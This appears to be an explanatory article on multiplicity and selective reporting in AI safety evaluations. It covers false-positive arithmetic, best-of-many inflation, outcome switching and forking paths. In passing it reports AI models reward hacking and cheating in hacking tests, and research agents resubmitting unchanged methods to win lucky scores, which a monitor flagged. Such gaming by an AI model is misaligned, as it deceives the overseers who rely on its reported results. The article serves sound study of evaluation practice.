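# Multiplicity and selective reporting of outcomes in AI safety evaluations

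## How one safety evaluation comes to report many results

A safety evaluation of an AI model measures how often the model behaves in a way its developers want to prevent, such as giving instructions for a weapon or flattering a user who is wrong. Researchers often run one to test a safety intervention, which is any change meant to make a model safer, such as a new training method, a filter on the model's output, or a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the user's messages). An evaluation usually yields dozens of results, some of them good or bad by luck, and someone then decides which ones go in the abstract. Multiplicity is the statistical term for the rise in the chance of a false finding as the number of comparisons grows. Selective reporting means publishing or emphasizing some of the measured results, chosen after seeing how they came out. The two make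 each other worse, because more results mean more lucky ones to choose from.

Both problems are older than language models. Statisticians such as John Tukey and Henry Scheffé worked on multiple comparisons in the 1950s, and the problem became a practical one in clinical trials, where a single trial may track several symptoms in several groups of patients on more than one treatment. Regulators now want confirmatory trials to keep the overall chance of a false positive below a fixed level, as *Graphical approaches for the control of generalized error rates* explains. Trialists mostly handle multiplicity by naming in advance one primary outcome that will decide the question. In a sample of trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Weighted false discovery rate controlling procedures for clinical trials* found that 84% named a single primary outcome and that the trials did little else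 to address multiplicity.

Psychologists took up this subject because of their field's replication crisis, when other laboratories repeated published experiments and could not reproduce many of the findings. Lyu, Peng and Hu (2018), in *P-Value, Confidence Intervals, and Statistical Inference*, cite surveys in which psychologists misinterpreted the p-value, the field's most common statistic. They warn that such misinterpretations may encourage p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

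### From one comparison to hundreds

The simplest evaluation of an intervention compares two versions of a model, one with the intervention and one without. An evaluator gives both versions the same set of prompts, designed to elicit one unsafe behaviour, applies a scoring rule that marks each answer safe or unsafe, and subtracts one failure rate from the other. If the original model fails on 60 of 500 prompts and the changed model fails on 40, the failure rate falls from 12% to 8%, a difference of four percentage points. An outcome is one measured behaviour together with its scoring rule.

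*ShallowDefend* (2026), a study of safety training for multi-turn conversations, reports nine figures for one trained model. Five give the share of safe answers on test suites of 516, 785, 500, 1,400 and 537 dialogues. Two measure over-refusal, the habit of turning down harmless requests, on sets of 250 and 340 prompts. The last two, from a conversation test and an average over six standard tasks, show whether the model has stayed useful. The over-refusal and usefulness tests are needed because a model that refused everything would do very well on the safety suites. The study also compares the model with rival training methods and repeats the work on a second base model, which adds more figures.

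Design choices that each look modest can multiply into hundreds of comparisons. Testing twelve behaviours on three models gives 36 comparisons. Using two prompt formats, such as a plain question and the same request inside a role-play, raises the total to 72. Scoring the answers with two LLM judges (language models that grade another model's answers) makes 144, and testing two training checkpoints of each model (copies saved at different points in training) makes 288.

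Comparing models with one another adds results even faster, because K models make K(K−1)/2 pairs. Four models give six comparisons, and nine give 36. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, describes a developer who must pick the best of eight models and five prompts using only 30 test items. Those choices give 40 combinations, which make 780 possible pairs.

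Published safety work shows the same growth on a smaller scale. *Mind the GAP* (2026) measured how different prompt conditions affect the safety of AI agents' tool calls. It planned 18 comparisons, three pairs of conditions for each of six models. It also broke the results down by scenario and prompt variant, and labelled those breakdowns exploratory, meaning that they were not part of the planned test. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compared three trained versions of a model, pair by pair, on ten safety prompts, for a total of 30 tests. A note with the results states that they are not corrected for multiple comparisons. Readers can count the tests in both papers, which they can't do for many evaluations.

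### What a p-value and a confidence interval mean

The fall from 60 failures to 40 could be luck, because a model's answers vary from one sample to the next and the 500 prompts are only a few of those an evaluator might have written. Researchers usually judge this with a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the intervention has no effect and every other assumption behind the calculation holds. A standard test that treats the answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.035 here, which is below the conventional 0.05 threshold for calling a result significant.

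That 0.035 is not the probability that the intervention does nothing. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) put this error first in a list of 25 misinterpretations in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They also point out an assumption that most textbook definitions leave out, that nobody picked the result for presentation because its p-value was small. A p-value of 0.035 loses its stated meaning if an evaluator ran a dozen tests and picked that result because its p-value was small.

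A confidence interval gives a range of effect sizes that are reasonably compatible with the data. In the example, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 0.3 to 7.7 percentage points. If evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times, and the assumptions held each time, 95% of their intervals would contain the true effect. The interval is more informative here than the p-value alone because it shows that the intervention might have removed most of the failures or almost none.

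Intervals also show when multiplicity hardly matters. In *ShallowDefend*, one training method applied to the model Qwen3-8B beat its strongest rival's average safety score by nearly nine times the half-width of the interval, and the two methods' intervals did not overlap on any of the five suites. A lucky choice of outcome does not explain a gap that large. *ShallowDefend* warns that its other safety conclusions are less evenly settled, and luck and the choice of outcome matter mainly when differences are modest.

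### The arithmetic of many tests

Suppose an intervention has no effect on anything. A single test at the 0.05 threshold then has a 5% chance of a false positive and a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the evaluator runs two tests that are statistically independent, the chance that both correctly find nothing is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. With m tests it is 0.95 multiplied by itself m times, so the chance of at least one false positive is

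1 − 0.95^m

If an evaluator tests a useless intervention on several independent outcomes at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 26% for six outcomes and 46% for twelve.

The formula counts errors in both directions, including cases where a harmless intervention seems to make the model worse. Only errors in the favourable direction help someone who wants to announce an improvement, and these occur half as often in each test. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), from the US drug regulator, the FDA, counts only favourable errors and gives a 22% chance of at least one across ten independent outcomes. The table shows both versions, along with the average number of false positives, m × 0.05.

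| Independent tests, no true effect | Average number of false positives | Chance of at least one false positive | Chance of at least one false improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 26% | 14% |
| 12 | 0.6 | 46% | 26% |
| 18 | 0.9 | 60% | 37% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 79% | 53% |
| 60 | 3 | 95% | 78% |

Outcomes in a safety evaluation are rarely independent, which changes the chance of at least one false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering 400 shared questions and compared all six pairs, repeating this 2,000 times. At least one false positive occurred in 19% of the runs, compared with the 26% expected if the comparisons were independent. The rate was lower because each model appears in three pairs. A model that scores well by luck looks good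 in all three, so the false positives are concentrated in fewer runs. If twelve tests were identical, the chance would be only 5%. For m tests at the 5% level, it can never exceed m × 0.05, which is 60% for twelve tests, regardless of how the outcomes are related.

All of this assumes that each test has a 5% false positive rate. But Arawjo found that tests run directly on LLM judges' scores give too many false positives, and for those tests the table understates the risk.

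A family is the set of tests across which an analyst adds up the risk of a false positive, and the family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in that set. Deciding which tests belong in the family is partly a matter of judgement, but leaving tests out because they were not reported is clearly a mistake. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, illustrates this with a ranking of nine models. The paper highlights only the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, but it corrects for all 36 pairs because the software tested all 36. It uses Holm's correction, which sets stricter thresholds when there are many tests, and three of the eight gaps were no longer significant after it was applied.

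Keeping the family-wise error rate low is demanding, since one false positive among a hundred tests counts as a failure. The false discovery rate is more lenient. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) defines it as the expected share of false positives among the results an analyst declares significant. An evaluator who holds this rate at 5% accepts that, on average over many evaluations, about one in twenty of the reported findings will be wrong. That may be acceptable for choosing which behaviours to examine more closely, but it is less suitable when a single finding will decide whether a model is released to the public.

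### Twelve behaviours, five significant results

A hypothetical evaluator tests an intervention on twelve behaviours, and the failure rate falls on every one. The two-sided p-values, from smallest to largest, are 0.003, 0.007, 0.011, 0.016, 0.038, 0.052, 0.14, 0.27, 0.41, 0.58, 0.73 and 0.90. Five are below 0.05 before any correction, and a sixth is just above it.

A useless intervention would produce an average of 0.6 p-values below 0.05 across the twelve outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, it would produce five or more only about once in 5,000 evaluations, so the five improvements are probably not all noise. Five would be less surprising if several outcomes share prompts or a judge, because chance can then lower their p-values together. But this reasoning does not establish which of the five improvements are real, and the evaluator needs to know that to claim that the intervention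 reduces a specific behavior such as sycophancy.

### How seldom AI evaluators run the tests

The evaluator in this example calculated p-values, which evaluators often don't do. The best evidence on ordinary practice is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of papers that introduce benchmarks, the standard test sets on which researchers compare language models. The review started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that did not fit, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445.

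Of the 445, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare their results. That figure counts either method, so the share that ran a significance test may be lower.

The figure has limits. Most papers had one main reviewer, and where two people coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Only 8.1% of the benchmarks were about alignment, the work of making models act as their developers intend. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so the figure can't be applied to system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a model at release. A reported difference may still be real when no statistical test was run, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, but readers can't tell whether it is.

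Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the share of answers that pass or fail. Such benchmarks typically report that share as a single figure with no confidence interval. Computing the interval for a simple proportion takes one line of code, so effort is unlikely to be the reason it is left out.

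Researchers who run significance tests also do not always correct for the number of tests. One researcher in information retrieval, the study of search systems, sampled 64 papers from his field's main conference in 2025 and found that 63 compared some measure several times. Of those, 25 ran significance tests, and only 8% of the 25 corrected for multiple comparisons. This was an informal count published on a blog, and none of it concerned safety.

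## How choosing among outcomes inflates a safety claim

An evaluator with a dozen results has to choose which ones go in the abstract, whether or not anyone ran a significance test. Usually, the evaluator ranks the behaviours by how far their failure rates fell and reports the one or two largest improvements, because the abstract has no room for more. The other results go into an appendix or are cut when the draft runs too long. The improvement reported in the abstract is then probably too large, even though nobody altered a figure.

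Sorting outcomes by the size of their measured differences causes the inflation. Each difference is the true effect plus some luck, good or bad, so an evaluator who sorts by size is partly sorting by luck. The largest difference has probably benefited from more good luck than most.

### How large the luckiest result gets

For example, an evaluation might measure twelve independent behaviours to test an intervention that has no effect. The model's true failure rate is 10% for each behaviour, with or without the intervention, and each version answers 500 prompts per behaviour. The standard error of one version's measured failure rate, meaning the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500), or 1.34 percentage points. The difference between the two versions' rates includes both errors, so its standard error is √2 times larger, about 1.9 points.

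For any behaviour named beforehand, the apparent improvement would average zero over many such evaluations. But the largest of twelve independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.9 points, an evaluator who measures twelve behaviours and reports the best one should therefore expect an improvement of about 3.1 points from a useless intervention. About half of it arises because the original model happened to fail more often than its true rate, and half because the changed model happened to fail less often. The evaluator would typically report in the abstract that the failure rate fell from 11.5% to 8.5%, a cut of more than a quarter.

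A difference of 3.1 points has a p-value of about 0.10 here, so a reader who required statistical significance would reject the safety claim in the typical case. But about a quarter of such evaluations would still produce a significant difference, and few benchmark papers report significance tests.

The table gives the expected size of the best apparent improvement for other designs, again with no true effect and a 10% failure rate.

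| Independent outcomes | 100 prompts per version | 500 prompts per version | 2,000 prompts per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.6 points | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 6 | 5.4 points | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 12 | 6.9 points | 3.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 30 | 8.7 points | 3.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 150 | 11.2 points | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |

The first few outcomes cause most of the inflation. With 500 prompts, going from one outcome to twelve adds 3.1 points, while going from twelve to 150 adds only another 1.9. Using more prompts reduces the inflation, but halving it takes four times as many. Outcomes that rise and fall together inflate the maximum less than independent ones because there is less variety to choose from.

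The same thing happens when the intervention works. Suppose it truly lowers all twelve failure rates by two points, from 10% to 8%. The largest of the twelve measured drops will be about five points. The intervention does help, but the reported effect is two and a half times the real one.

If the evaluator writes 500 new prompts for the winning behaviour and tests both versions again, the measured improvement will on average fall back to the true effect, which is zero in the first example and two points in the second. The drop happens because the evaluator picked the first result for being high, not because the intervention has become less effective. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The prompts need to be new because rerunning the old ones gives new answers but keeps whatever luck there was in the choice of prompts. The evaluator also has to report the second result however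 it turns out.

### Omission, switching, composites and emphasis

The hypothetical evaluator with twelve p-values, five of them below 0.05, could mislead readers in several ways without reporting a false number. Suppose the plan named compliance with harmful requests as the primary outcome, and the results were p = 0.27 for compliance and p = 0.003 for sycophancy.

The crudest option is omission. If the paper reports only the five significant outcomes, readers see an intervention that worked on everything it was tested on, and they can't know that seven other tests exist. Omission does the most harm when the missing outcome would have shown the intervention's downside. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that make models safer. One side experiment used StrongREJECT, a test of whether a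 model helps with harmful requests. The methods that passed a check for over-refusal closed 43.1% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. The methods that failed the check closed 95.2%, and an evaluator who left out the over-refusal test could have reported that figure. Some of the methods that failed such checks produced models that hardly answered harmless requests, with compliance as low as 6%.

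Developers' system cards leave out whole outcomes too. Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model processes, but VentureBeat found no figure for it. Anthropic reported that, before safeguards engaged, an attacker that adapted as it went succeeded in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments. Another developer's card gave only a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks. VentureBeat warns against comparing the two figures because they come from different tests, but a hurried reader will compare them anyway. This makes the developer that ran the harder test and disclosed more look worse, which gives other developers a reason to disclose less.

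Outcome switching is even harder for readers to notice, because the evaluator writes the paper as though sycophancy had been the primary outcome all along. The p-value is still 0.003, but readers take it for the result of the one test that was meant to decide the question, when it was the lowest of twelve. Readers can catch this only if they have the original plan.

An evaluator can inflate a safety claim further by combining several outcomes into a single score, called a composite, after seeing the results. For the intervention that does nothing, averaging the four best of its twelve results gives an apparent improvement of about 1.9 points. That is less than the 3.1 points of the single best result, but the average of four independent outcomes also has half the standard error, 0.95 points. The composite is therefore about two standard errors from zero, with a p-value near 0.04. So if the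 evaluator chooses the four outcomes afterwards and then runs an ordinary test, a useless intervention will yield a "significant" composite roughly half the time. A composite called "overall honesty" will also sound less hand-picked than a single test would.

Composites fixed in advance don't have this problem, and some of them guard against selection. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study had to raise a geometric mean over several benchmarks. That mean falls to zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve on the untrained model's, so an agent could not succeed by doing very well on only one.

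The mildest form is true but one-sided emphasis. All twelve results are in the paper, correctly labelled, but the abstract mentions only sycophancy. This is much less serious than omission because anyone who reads the full table can correct the impression, though most people who hear of a result never open the table. Even one experiment can support opposite summaries. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that in OpenAI's hallucination tests, Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time to avoid false statements. One writer could describe a model that declines to answer rather than make things up, and another could describe a model that is useless for most questions.

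Evaluators can inflate a safety claim this way without being dishonest. When an outcome fails to improve, a careful evaluator reads the transcripts, finds that the LLM judge mislabelled some answers, and drops the outcome as unreliable. That decision may well be right. But the evaluator probably didn't read the transcripts for the outcomes that improved, where the same judge may have made the same kind of mistakes in favour of the safety claim. Checking only the disappointing outcomes therefore selects for favourable ones.

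People also select the most alarming results, and a headline based on the most frightening transcript has the same fault as an abstract based on the largest improvement. Anthropic published transcripts of worrying behaviour with rough estimates of how often each behaviour arises, but cautioned readers about those estimates because the researchers had deliberately searched for interesting failures. They had often tailored the scenarios to the models they were working on, so a lower rate in another model might only mean that nobody had found the scenario that would elicit the behaviour.

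### A tracker with several winners

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of leading models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which is based on reporting by TechCrunch, gives rates for two of the benchmarks, reward hacking (in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task) and prompt injection.

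| Model | Developer | Reward hacking, 25 scenarios | Compromised by prompt injection within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | not given |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | not given |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | not given | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google DeepMind | not given | 2.5% |
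| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | not given | 94.3% |

OpenAI can truthfully say that its model had the lowest rate of reward hacking. Google can also truthfully say that its models were the hardest to hijack, without mentioning Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic came first on neither measure, but OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on reward hacking, and Anthropic's were close behind Google's on prompt injection. Anthropic could therefore claim to do well on both, which might matter more than either first place to a buyer who wants a model without a glaring weakness.

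News outlets also chose which outcomes to emphasize. iAfrica's headline is about the gap between open and closed models, while UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lead with reward hacking. All three report model-by-model rates for the same two of the seventeen benchmarks, and the gaps in the table come from their reporting. None gives both rates for any model in the table, so readers can't check whether the most honest model is also easy to hijack. Fakti does note that a model's performance can vary considerably by type of test.

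A developer doesn't need a particularly good model to find a favorable result among 17 benchmarks. The coverage names models from seven developers. If each developer had one model, all the models were equally safe, and the benchmarks were independent, each developer would have a 93% chance of coming first on at least one benchmark by luck, since 1 − (6/7)^17 is 0.93. Luck can't explain the tracker's large gaps, such as 0.8% against 62.8%, but it could easily decide the order near the top. With 25 scenarios, a rate of 4.1% is equivalent to reward hacking in about one scenario, and the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models is smaller than that. A rate of 0.8% can't come from 25 single pass-or-fail runs, so Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario many times or gave partial scores. Repeated runs give a more precise measure of how a model behaves on those 25 scenarios, but little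 information about how it would do on a different 25.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ranked developers differently on a similar behaviour. It measured how often models broke the rules in hacking tests that asked them to find a hidden string in a simulated system. The Decoder reports rates of 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models. Anthropic's models cheated less than OpenAI's in these tests, whereas OpenAI's best model cheated less than Anthropic's on the tracker. The two results don't conflict, because AISI tested older models on different tasks, but they show that a claim such as "our models cheat least" has no definite meaning unless it names the test.

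Gray Swan sells its services to several of the companies it ranks. In a May 2026 press release announcing $40 million of new investment, Gray Swan (2026) said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use it and that 11 recent system cards cite it. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* also lists Google DeepMind, xAI and ByteDance as clients, and reports that Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On the company's site, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers testing before release. Gray Swan also built 12 of its new benchmarks with Nvidia.

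Gray Swan says it funds the public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and the rankings don't appear to favour its customers. Two clients, xAI and Google DeepMind, have the worst reward-hacking rates in the coverage, and Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection. Gray Swan's ties to customers would matter more when it chooses what to measure. Because it helps developers fix prompt injection, it has a commercial reason to make prompt injection prominent, even if every number it publishes is right.

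In the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, which involved no outside company, different models also did best on different tests. Anthropic's testers found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with requests to plan attacks or design bioweapons. OpenAI's testers found Claude good at following complex instructions but more prone to some jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). Anthropic reported some concern about misuse and sycophancy in every model, including its own, except o3. It also acknowledged that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models on tasks with external tools. Developers rarely volunteer that a competitor's model did better, but the arrangement may have encouraged them to, since each company knew the other would also publish.

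### Searching automatically for the best intervention

Researchers choose among interventions as well as among the outcomes of one intervention, and Chen and colleagues had AI agents do this at scale. They studied ten alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy and power seeking, and assigned five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each. An agent would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any result, train a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, and get back scores on three to five benchmarks. A shared leaderboard ranked the methods, and the agents built on those that scored well. They tried 44 methods for reward hacking, 221 for sycophancy, and between those numbers for each of the other eight failures.

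The winner was the method with the highest score that had not clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Winning methods closed 96% of the gap to a perfect score on reward hacking, 82% on deception and 26% on sycophancy, but these figures come from the same benchmarks used to pick the winners. The agents never saw the test questions, but they saw a score after every attempt, and selecting the highest score is enough to favour a lucky method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare the agents with human researchers, writing that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 methods.

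A rough calculation suggests the size of this inflation. The benchmarks have about 200 test examples on average, so a model that scores near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points on each. The luckiest of 150 equally good methods would then score about nine points too high on a single benchmark, or four to five points too high on an average of three to five benchmarks, which is around a tenth of the gap to a perfect score. The real bias should be smaller, because the methods were not equally good and the winner's lead was partly real. A tenth of the gap hardly matters next to 82% on deception, but it would be a large part of the 26% on sycophancy.

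Some agents deliberately tried to exploit the noise. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One such rerun reached the top three of its leaderboard, though none became a reported result. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of a less visible problem, in which optimisation pressure leaves an automated researcher's mistakes concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also argues that people may combine even correct findings into overconfident safety assessments.

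The study does better than most at testing its results on data that played no part in the selection. For each failure, the researchers kept back one benchmark that the agents never optimized. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on that benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers then used the benchmark to choose among the leading methods for further testing, which, as they acknowledge, made it part of the selection. They didn't use Petri to choose methods. Petri is an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios, talks to the model under test and scores the worst thing it does from 1 to 10. On Petri, the chosen methods were safer than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. This is good evidence that the interventions work, but it doesn't confirm the 82%, because Petri uses a different scale.

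For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from further down the leaderboard, running 100 audits for each method. Lower scores indicate greater safety.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

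The winning method was no safer than a middling one on deception. On prompt injection, the winner gained 6.6 points and the middling method gained 6.2. The study offers several explanations, including that only so much can be learned from the benchmarks and that small models may have little room to improve. Lucky scores at the top of the leaderboard would produce a similar pattern. Two failures with four methods each are too few to distinguish these explanations, and the study presents the matter as a question. Whatever the cause, someone who read only the leaderboard would expect the winner to be much better than a middling method, and the audits don't show that.

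A gain on one benchmark can fail to carry over to others even when it isn't due to luck. In another experiment, the agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, and the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks the same method closed −11.9% and 2.0%, so it made the model worse on one and barely changed the other. New prompts from the first benchmark would not have revealed this, because the method had learned that benchmark. The paper's text covers only those two related benchmarks and concludes that the method was specific to one benchmark. However, the accompanying chart includes a third that the agents did not optimize, InjecAgent, on which the method closed 69.4% of the gap. The paper is careful, but its emphasis here is one-sided and favours a disappointing conclusion. A larger trial on jailbreaks supports that conclusion better. Agents trained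 and scored 453 methods, and the winners' gains on one benchmark mostly failed to appear on the others.

Accounts of a study tend to report fewer outcomes the further removed they are from the paper. Anthropic's announcement of the study uses deception as its example, and the agents did better on deception than on any other failure except reward hacking. The announcement reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, slightly above the paper's 82%, and that human researchers closed 20%. The 20% appears to be an average over human ideas, because the paper's chart for deception includes a human idea that closed at least half the gap. If so, the announcement compares the best of many automated attempts with a typical human one. The humans also had no chance to test and revise their ideas, which is why the paper does not present this as a direct comparison.

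The claim about capability also loses detail outside the appendix. Anthropic's announcement says the fixes worked without degrading capabilities, and the paper's abstract says they preserve general capability. A summary on Anthropic's research blog, also by Chen and colleagues, says "largely preserving", which is closer to the data in the appendix. Scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions, fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was within its margin of error, so each method passed the capability check. At these sample sizes, the check can detect only falls larger than about 11 to 13 points. The appendix says the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged.

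All ten scores fell, which is hard to attribute to chance even though no single fall is significant. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. That figure overstates the evidence, because the ten methods used only five different starting models and the same 200 test prompts. But even five independent scores would all fall by chance only 3% of the time. The check also removed the methods that did worst on IFEval, so the remaining scores probably make the loss look a little smaller than it is. The full paper supports the conclusion that the interventions make small models safer on the behaviours tested and probably somewhat less able to follow instructions, but the abstract doesn't mention the effect on instruction following.

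In a last experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 look for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Petri was the independent check in the main experiments, but this time the agent optimized the Petri score itself, which left no untouched test. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Because that attempt was selected by its Petri score, the 65% has the same upward bias as any other best-of-many result.

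## How scoring and analysis choices add hidden comparisons

A paper that reports a single outcome may still have dozens of comparisons behind it. Before reporting that an intervention cut the rate of harmful answers from 12% to 8%, an evaluator has to choose the wording around each request, the answer format, the judge that scores the answers, how to handle incomplete answers, and the statistical test. Most of these choices have several reasonable options, and a different option would change the two percentages a little. The table lists a modest set of options for one outcome on one model.

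| Choice | Options | What it changes | What another researcher needs to try a different option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template (the fixed text around each request) | 3 | the data | access to the model |
| Answer format, such as free text or multiple choice | 2 | the data | access to the model |
| Sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into each answer) | 2 | the data | access to the model |
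| LLM judge or refusal classifier (a program that detects refusals) | 3 | the data | the saved answers |
| Rule for excluding broken or ambiguous answers | 2 | the analysis | the saved answers and scores |
| Statistical model | 2 | the analysis | the saved scores |

These options allow 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 versions of the result, and the paper usually reports one.

The 144 versions differ less than 144 separate behaviours would, because many of them score the same answers. Suppose an intervention does nothing, the evaluator has 500 prompts per version of the model, and twelve ways of computing the result correlate with one another at 0.8. Most of the chance variation is then shared by all twelve, so picking the best result inflates the apparent improvement less. On average, the best of the twelve shows an improvement of 1.4 points, compared with 3.1 points for the best of twelve independent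 outcomes. The chance that at least one of the twelve shows a significant improvement is about 9%, which is well below the 26% for independent outcomes but almost four times the 2.5% for a single analysis fixed in advance.

A new prompt or temperature produces different answers, and a new judge gives the same answers different labels. Exclusion rules and statistical models change only what the evaluator computes from those labels. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, sees little difference between choices in processing data and choices in analysing them, since both give a researcher room to reach a different result. However, some choices are much easier for others to check. A sceptical reader with the saved scores can try another statistical test in minutes, but trying another prompt template requires access to a model that the developer may have withdrawn.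 Rescoring existing answers is easier than generating new ones, and it can matter a lot. In a study of scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent), using a keyword classifier would have changed four of the five exploratory findings. A second judge can also shift corrected p-values.

### When the evaluator ran only one analysis

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that multiplicity can arise even when an analyst looks at the data, makes sensible choices and runs only one test. Many evaluators would say that they worked this way and never tried 144 versions.

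Gelman and Loken write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is all the choices about coding, exclusions and comparisons. A researcher who preregisters fixes φ before seeing y, while one who fishes computes the test under many values of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think most researchers do something in between, which they write as T(y; φ(y)). These researchers run one test, but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently.

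Tests the evaluator never ran matter because a p-value is calculated over all the data sets that might have occurred if the intervention had no effect, so it depends on which analyses the evaluator would have run on those other data sets. Gelman and Loken admit that criticizing people for analyses they never ran may seem unfair, but they see no way to use p-values without accepting such criticism.

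Suppose an evaluator tries an intervention on 500 plain requests and 500 role-play requests. The failure rate falls more on the role-play requests, so she runs a significance test only on those, reasoning that plain requests rarely elicit failures anyway. If the rate had fallen more on the plain requests, she would have tested only those, reasoning that role-play confuses the judge. Either argument is reasonable, but she chose the test after seeing the results. If the intervention does nothing, her test has a 4.9% chance of showing a significant improvement, compared with 2.5% for a test chosen beforehand. She would have the same 4.9% chance if she ran both tests and hid the worse result.

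In one of Gelman and Loken's real cases, which involves a scoring choice, psychologists tested whether upper-body strength, measured by arm circumference, affected men's views on economic redistribution, and whether the effect depended on social class. In the American sample, the result was not significant with the questionnaire they had used in Denmark. Two of its items turned out to be unreliable in the United States, and the result became significant once the psychologists dropped them. Dropping unreliable items is good practice in itself, but the p-value is hard to interpret if researchers decide to do so after seeing the results. Much the same is true when an evaluator discards the prompts on which two judges disagree.

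An analysis choice can add a hidden comparison even when the researcher doesn't make it in response to the result. In an example from the psychologist Mark Rubin, a researcher sees that self-esteem scores are skewed and takes their logarithms so that they suit a t-test. The reason is technically sound, but the choice still depends on the data, and Rubin says it raises the chance of a false positive.

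Gelman and Loken also describe how a researcher with several measures of the same thing may infer that the one giving a significant result is the least noisy. That inference may be right, but it is a mistake to then draw conclusions from that measure alone. An evaluator who finds an effect with one LLM judge and none with another will be tempted to reason the same way and call the first judge more sensitive.

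Gelman and Loken point out that these choices matter little when effects are large, samples are big and measurement is good. A fall from 60% to 5% will show up with any reasonable judge.

### Thirteen million labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions when a language model labels the data. They use "hacking" in the sense of p-hacking, not computer security, and they count honest mistakes as well as deliberate manipulation. They study text annotation in social science, where researchers have a model sort tweets, news articles or party manifestos into categories and then run statistics on the categories.

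The 37 annotation tasks came from 21 published data sets that already had labels from people or another trusted source. Eighteen models, ranging from open models with about one billion parameters to GPT-4o, labelled the texts at temperature 0. Each task had five to seven prompts (199 across all tasks), which gives 90 to 126 combinations of model and prompt per task. The models produced 13 million labels in total.

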